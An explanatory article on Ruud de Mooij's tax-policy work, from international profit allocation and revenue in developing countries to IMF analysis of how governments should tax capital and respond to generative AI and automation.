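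Suppose a group earns €100 million and reports €80 million of it in a low-tax country that has 5 percent of its staff and none of its customers. That country could tax €5 million if the formula used staff numbers and nothing if it used sales. Low-tax countries that attract profits on paper lose either way, but the choice matters a lot to others. A poor country that mines copper for export has many of a group's workers and few of its customers, so it would do well under a formula based on staff and badly under one based on sales. But a formula based on staff gives the group a reason to move jobs to low-tax countries, whereas it cannot easily move its customers.

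Residual profit allocation is a compromise in which each country first taxes a normal return on the activities within its borders, and a formula divides only the profit above that. The copper-mining country would keep the tax on the mine's normal return even if the formula divided the remaining profit by sales.

In 2021 most countries agreed on a reform that included a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals. If a subsidiary pays only 5 percent where it operates, another country, usually the parent company's, can collect the other 10. Countries still treat subsidiaries separately, but companies gain less from shifting profits. De Mooij had supported a minimum rate for the European Union in 2004. In a February 2023 blog post with Alexander Klemm and Christophe Waerzeggers, he urged countries to carry out the 2021 agreement.

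### Raising revenue in developing countries

In *The Art of Taxation*, Baer and de Mooij (2026) warned developing countries not to expect too much from such agreements, arguing that international cooperation helps but cannot replace a capable tax office at home. They cited research suggesting that growth and the quality of government stagnate in countries that collect less than 15 percent of national income in taxes. More than 70 developing economies are below that level, and many could raise another 4 to 5 percent of national income.

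Governments could raise much of this money from existing taxes. Exemptions and reduced rates often cost 3 to 4 percent of national income, and unpaid value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption, costs developing economies another 3 percent on average. Baer and de Mooij therefore preferred broad taxes with moderate rates, and advised governments to collect them through employers and banks where possible. Registering every street trader achieves little, because many don't earn enough to owe tax.

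They also recommended taxes on tobacco, alcohol and fossil fuels. De Mooij had continued to work on carbon taxes at the IMF, where he edited a guide for policymakers with Ian Parry and Keen in 2012. In October 2023 he and three colleagues, including Era Dabla-Norris, argued in a blog post that governments need a mix of policies to limit global warming while keeping public debt under control. A government trying to do both needs the revenue from a carbon tax even if the tax produces no double dividend.

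Six weeks after *The Art of Taxation* appeared, the charity Oxfam criticised the IMF for paying too little attention to the rich. Oxfam's *Wealth largely absent from IMF tax guidance, benefiting the rich* (2026) examined 1,049 tax recommendations to 125 countries between 2022 and 2024 and found that only 30 concerned taxes on net wealth or capital gains. Oxfam classed 52 percent of the advice to high-income countries as progressive, meaning it would place more of the burden on the rich. It classed 59 percent of the advice to low- and lower-middle-income countries as regressive.

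The recommendations came from the IMF's regular reviews of member economies (Article IV reports), so the count excludes the separate advice that governments request from the Tax Policy Division. It also appears to leave out property taxes, which Baer and de Mooij consider underused in most developing economies. But the two sides do disagree about VAT. Baer and de Mooij value it as an efficient source of revenue, while Oxfam wants the IMF to discourage heavy reliance on consumption taxes, which take a larger share of income from poor households because they save less. Whether a higher VAT leaves those households worse off also depends on how much of the revenue the government spends on them.

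Oxfam added that inequality had grown in 25 percent of the poorer countries that received mostly regressive advice, compared with 11 percent of those that received mostly progressive advice. This does not prove that the advice was the cause, since the countries may have differed in other ways or not followed it.

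## From taxing capital to writing on generative AI

De Mooij asked in an essay for the accounting firm KPMG, apparently from 2018, whether governments should tax capital more so that they could tax work less. Taxes often take 40 to 60 percent of the cost of employing someone, especially in Europe and Latin America, and he agreed that this reduces employment. But he doubted that capital could bear much more of the burden. People save out of wages that the government has already taxed, so a tax on their savings discourages both work and saving. A tax on companies may also fall on workers. If a small country taxes profits, investors move money abroad until the remaining investments earn enough to cover the tax. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less.

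He made an exception for economic rent, the profit above the minimum return that investors need. A government can limit its corporate tax to rent, and so avoid discouraging investment, by granting an allowance for equity or letting companies deduct the whole cost of an investment at once. De Mooij concluded that ending exemptions for capital income would raise some money, but that a major shift in taxation from labour to capital was unlikely to do much for employment.

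In 2023 he co-wrote two blog posts on digital technology that the IMF lists. In July he, Katherine Baer, Shafik Hebous and Michael Keen warned that the anonymity of crypto assets causes problems for tax systems, particularly VAT. In September he, David Amaglobeli and Mariano Moszoro argued that governments can use digital systems to collect revenue and spend it more efficiently. De Mooij does not seem to have explained how he came to work on AI, so it is an inference that these posts led to the 2024 note.

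In June 2024 Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024), in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, examined how governments should respond to AI that produces text, images and other content. They expected it to spread faster than earlier technologies and to replace skilled office work as well as routine jobs. Era Dabla-Norris and de Mooij led the work, with Fernanda Brollo, Daniel Garcia-Macia, Tibor Hanappi, Li Liu and Anh Nguyen as co-authors. The paper is an IMF staff note, published to encourage debate, and does not represent the IMF's official position.

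### How tax rules can favour software

Governments already tax some kinds of investment more heavily than others. Economists compare them with the marginal effective tax rate (METR), which measures how far taxation raises the return that a new investment needs to break even:

METR = (required return before tax − return investors need after tax) ÷ required return before tax

As in the debt bias example, suppose investors need a 5 percent return and the corporate tax rate is 25 percent, so €100 raised from shareholders must earn €6.67 a year before tax. If the company spends the money on a building that keeps its value, the METR is 1.67 ÷ 6.67, or 25 percent.

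Now suppose the company spends €100 on software that lasts one year, and the government lets it deduct the whole cost immediately. The deduction saves €25 in tax on the company's other profits, so the software's net cost is €75. If it brings in €105 a year later, the company keeps €78.75 after tax, which is 5 percent more than €75. So the software breaks even with a pre-tax return of 5 percent, and its METR is zero. This company would buy software that earns 5.5 percent and turn down a building that earns 6 percent.

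The effect on jobs depends on what the asset does. Brollo and colleagues cite evidence that machinery mostly makes workers more productive, while computers help skilled workers and replace unskilled ones. Software generally replaces labour. When it becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms increase their use of it relative to labour by an estimated 1.7 percent. AI may help workers or replace them, depending on how a firm uses it.

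Most countries, especially developing ones, tax software and computers more heavily than buildings. Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore are among those that do the opposite. The United States began letting taxpayers deduct the full cost of software and computers immediately in 2018, and Germany introduced a similar rule in 2021. Brollo and colleagues advised countries with such preferences to reconsider them because they may speed up job losses. They also warned that countries that tax these assets heavily may hold back the use of AI and lose productivity.

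The United States did not follow this advice. By the time the note appeared, the share of the cost that companies could deduct immediately had fallen to 60 percent, but Congress permanently restored the full deduction in July 2025. Companies must still spread the deduction for an office building over 39 years.

The IMF has since published estimates in its October 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* that support immediate deduction as a general rule. Lawder (2026), in *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue*, reported that the capital stock would eventually grow by 6.4 percent in advanced economies and 8.2 percent in low-income developing ones if companies could deduct investment costs immediately while governments continued to tax rents. This fits the 2024 advice if the deduction covers buildings as well as software, because both would then have a METR of zero. But in a country that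 now taxes software more heavily than buildings, the same reform would make it relatively cheaper to replace workers.

### Should governments tax automation?

Some economists would go further and put a special tax on machines or software that replace workers. The usual argument against such a tax comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that taxes should not distort how firms produce. Suppose software can do for €90 what a worker does for €100. If the worker finds another job worth as much, society gains €10 from the switch, but a €20 tax on the software would prevent it. By this argument, governments should let firms use the cheapest method and then tax people's incomes.

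This argument is weaker if the worker cannot find another job. The firm still saves €10, but society now spends €90 on software while the worker produces nothing, and taxpayers may have to pay unemployment benefit. Brollo and colleagues discuss two models in which a tax on automation helps in such cases. In the model of Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, the tax prevents the automation that saves firms the least, but it is the best policy only if the government cannot change its general taxes on capital and labour. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi focus on displaced workers who cannot borrow to get through a period without work, and find that a tax helps during the transition but not in the long run.

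Another possible reason to tax robots is that, if they push down low wages, a tax can narrow the gap between low and high earners. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimate that the best rate is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's price. But robots have mostly replaced workers in the middle of the wage range. Protecting those workers narrows their gap with higher earners but widens their gap with lower earners, so a subsidy for robots might even be better than a tax. The effects of generative AI on wages are even harder to predict, because it may replace workers at many skill levels.

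Brollo and colleagues used a two-sector model economy to examine slow adjustment. In one sector, the machines and software that can replace workers become four times as productive by 2030. Employment there falls by 20 percent over about 15 years. Some workers need retraining before they can move to the other sector, so unemployment rises for a time. In the long run, wages are about 15 percent higher and unemployment is lower than at the start.

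The 20 percent is an assumption. Brollo and colleagues chose the size of the shock to match a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that automation would replace 20 to 30 percent of working time by 2030. The favourable outcome also depends on the second sector, where the technology does not improve and firms need more workers as the first sector grows. If AI could do the work in both sectors, people who lost their jobs would have fewer other jobs to move into.

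The government in the model has to pay for unemployment benefits during the transition. It can tax labour income or put a temporary tax on the automated capital. The automation tax slows the replacement of workers, so unemployment rises less, but productivity and average wages are lower over the 15 years. This tax leaves society worse off if workers can change sectors at modest cost, but better off if the cost is high, even if the government attaches no value to redistribution.

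### Why the note still rejects a tax on AI

Despite this result, Brollo and colleagues advised against a special tax on AI. Tax law would have to distinguish software that replaces workers from software that helps them, and the same program may do both in one office. If the rates differed, companies could relabel their software to pay the lower rate. They could also produce the AI abroad or move it there.

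Dabla-Norris and de Mooij also wrote, in the IMF blog post *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024), that a chatbot could not pay such a tax and that "only people can do that". De Mooij had made the same point about corporations in the KPMG essay. It is a reason to ask who would bear the tax, but it applies equally to the company taxes he supports.

The practical objections show that a real government would find it hard to copy the tax in the simulation, where the government can recognise automated capital and tax only that, but they do not refute the simulation itself. Brollo and colleagues accepted that faster and deeper job losses would strengthen the case for taxing AI, but they did not test whether a cruder tax would be worthwhile in a severe disruption. Their answer is therefore incomplete for severe disruption, though it is convincing if the disruption is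 modest.

Their own proposal to reconsider tax breaks for software has a similar weakness, because the breaks also cover programs that help workers. But it requires less precision, since a government can remove the preference by treating software like other assets, without deciding which programs replace people.

They recommended taxing the carbon emissions from AI's electricity use, since a tax on AI itself would be a cruder way to reduce those emissions.

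### Stronger taxes on capital income

Brollo and colleagues would instead tax capital income in general more heavily, partly because so much of it goes to a small group. In the European countries they examined, the top 10 percent of earners receive 20 to 30 percent of all labour income, while the 10 percent with the most capital income receive 60 to 95 percent of all capital income. If AI increases profits at the expense of wages, inequality will probably rise.

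It would also reduce tax revenue wherever governments tax capital less than labour. If a company pays an employee €50,000 and the government taxes this at 40 percent, it collects €20,000. If AI replaces the employee and the whole amount becomes profit, a 25 percent tax raises only €12,500. The government loses €7,500 and may also have to support the unemployed worker. A gap between the two rates also encourages business owners to report their earnings as profit, as de Mooij and Nicodème had shown.

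Advanced economies taxed labour and capital income at similar average rates in the early 1980s, but by 2018 the rate on labour was almost 10 percentage points higher. Taxes on capital fell considerably in the United States, Germany and Japan, while in France and Italy the gap grew mainly because taxes on labour rose. Developing economies generally still tax capital more than labour, so this part of the argument applies less to them.

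Brollo and colleagues also suggested that lower corporate taxes had reduced labour's share of national income, but the evidence for this is weak. They report a significant effect for 42 economies, but their detailed results show no significant effect in the full sample and only a marginally significant one in advanced economies. In advanced economies, a cut of one percentage point in the corporate tax rate is associated with a fall of 0.1 points in labour's share. Together with higher top rates of income tax, the cuts between 2005 and 2018 would explain a decline of about 0.6 points.

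To raise taxes on capital, Brollo and colleagues proposed using the global minimum tax to strengthen the corporate tax, and adding a tax on excess profits in any industry. They also wanted countries to exchange more information about offshore accounts and to tax capital gains more effectively. In the United States, for example, a gain that an investor has not realised before death is never subject to income tax.

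De Mooij presented these measures rather cautiously to the press. "We think that these are options that countries can explore," he said, as quoted in *Countries need to take 'agile approach' in age of AI, IMF says* (Fitzgerald, 2024). The article mentions a global minimum wealth tax, but the note refers to the minimum tax on companies.

The note is more favourable to capital taxes than the KPMG essay. De Mooij argued in the essay that the best tax on capital income might differ from the tax on labour, partly because capital can easily move abroad, whereas the note calls for similar rates. One reason for the change may be the 2021 agreement on a minimum tax, which limits what companies gain by moving profits. The essay was about paying for lower taxes on labour, while the note is mainly about protecting revenue and paying for education and social programmes. Brollo and colleagues thought general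 cuts in labour taxes might be too expensive and preferred credits for low earners. Since the note has seven authors, it does not show how far de Mooij himself had changed his mind.

Part of the revenue would support people who lose their jobs. In the model, benefits that rise temporarily with unemployment work better than permanently higher ones, which discourage people from looking for work. Training reduces unemployment further. Brollo and colleagues also examined the spread of industrial robots in the United States between 2000 and 2007. Robots reduced wages about two-thirds less in states with generous unemployment insurance, possibly because people there had time to find a suitable job. The insurance did not change the effect of robots on employment. Brollo and colleagues advise against unconditional payments to everyone for now, but say that they may become necessary if AI makes much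 human work redundant.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The IMF lists no blog post on AI by de Mooij after June 2024, but several of his colleagues and former co-authors have continued the work. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), written under Dabla-Norris's guidance, summarised a workshop that the IMF held in December 2025. About 50 economists and AI experts discussed two scenarios, both assuming that AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. Firms adopt AI slowly and unevenly in the first scenario, and quickly throughout the economy in the second, where many people lose their jobs.

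Barhoumi and colleagues again advised governments to avoid "robot taxes" and to tax rents and personal capital income. They were less confident about the corporate tax, and expected higher rates to replace only part of the lost tax on wages because capital is mobile and countries compete for it. The problem would be worst in countries that mainly buy AI services from abroad. These conclusions rest on the workshop participants' judgement, not on new estimates. The rapid-adoption scenario also resembles the conditions under which a temporary automation tax raised welfare in the 2024 simulation, and the participants did not reconcile that result with their advice against robot taxes.

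The IMF's public position has remained much the same. At its annual meetings in October 2026, managing director Kristalina Georgieva warned that AI could shift the economy from labour towards capital, according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). The following month, *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (Mann, 2026) reported that the IMF was not proposing a tax on AI but wanted countries to prepare for a smaller tax base. In *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* (2026), Hebous and Klemm, who have both written with de Mooij, also rejected special taxes on AI and recommended taxing rents.

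Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, agree that governments should not tax robots or computing power at this stage. They also expect taxes on labour to raise less, since labour's share of income has already fallen in recent decades. But they would replace much of the lost revenue with taxes on consumption. A saver who earns 5 percent and reinvests it would pay tax on that return every year under a capital income tax, but only when spending the money under a consumption tax. They would tax rents but exempt the normal return to capital, to avoid discouraging the investment that AI requires. De Mooij had described this argument in the KPMG essay without fully accepting it.

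Because consumption taxes usually weigh more on poor households, Korinek and Lockwood suggest progressive rates on annual spending, calculated as income minus net savings. This would tax a rich person's spending heavily but would not tax a fortune while it stayed invested. Brollo and colleagues worry about the concentration of wealth itself, so the choice between the two proposals depends partly on whether one objects to unequal wealth or only to unequal consumption.

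The two groups are not entirely independent. Anton Korinek helped organise the IMF workshop, and *Public finance in the age of AI*, the technical paper behind the Brookings article, acknowledges comments from Dabla-Norris and Nguyen. Korinek is also an unpaid member of an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.

The technical paper also considers a later stage in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest most of their earnings, leaving little human income or consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would let governments tax the resources that these systems accumulate, and compare the problem to harvesting. A government that took too much at once would have less to take later, as happens with overfishing. The best tax rate would depend on how much people prefer to consume now rather than later.
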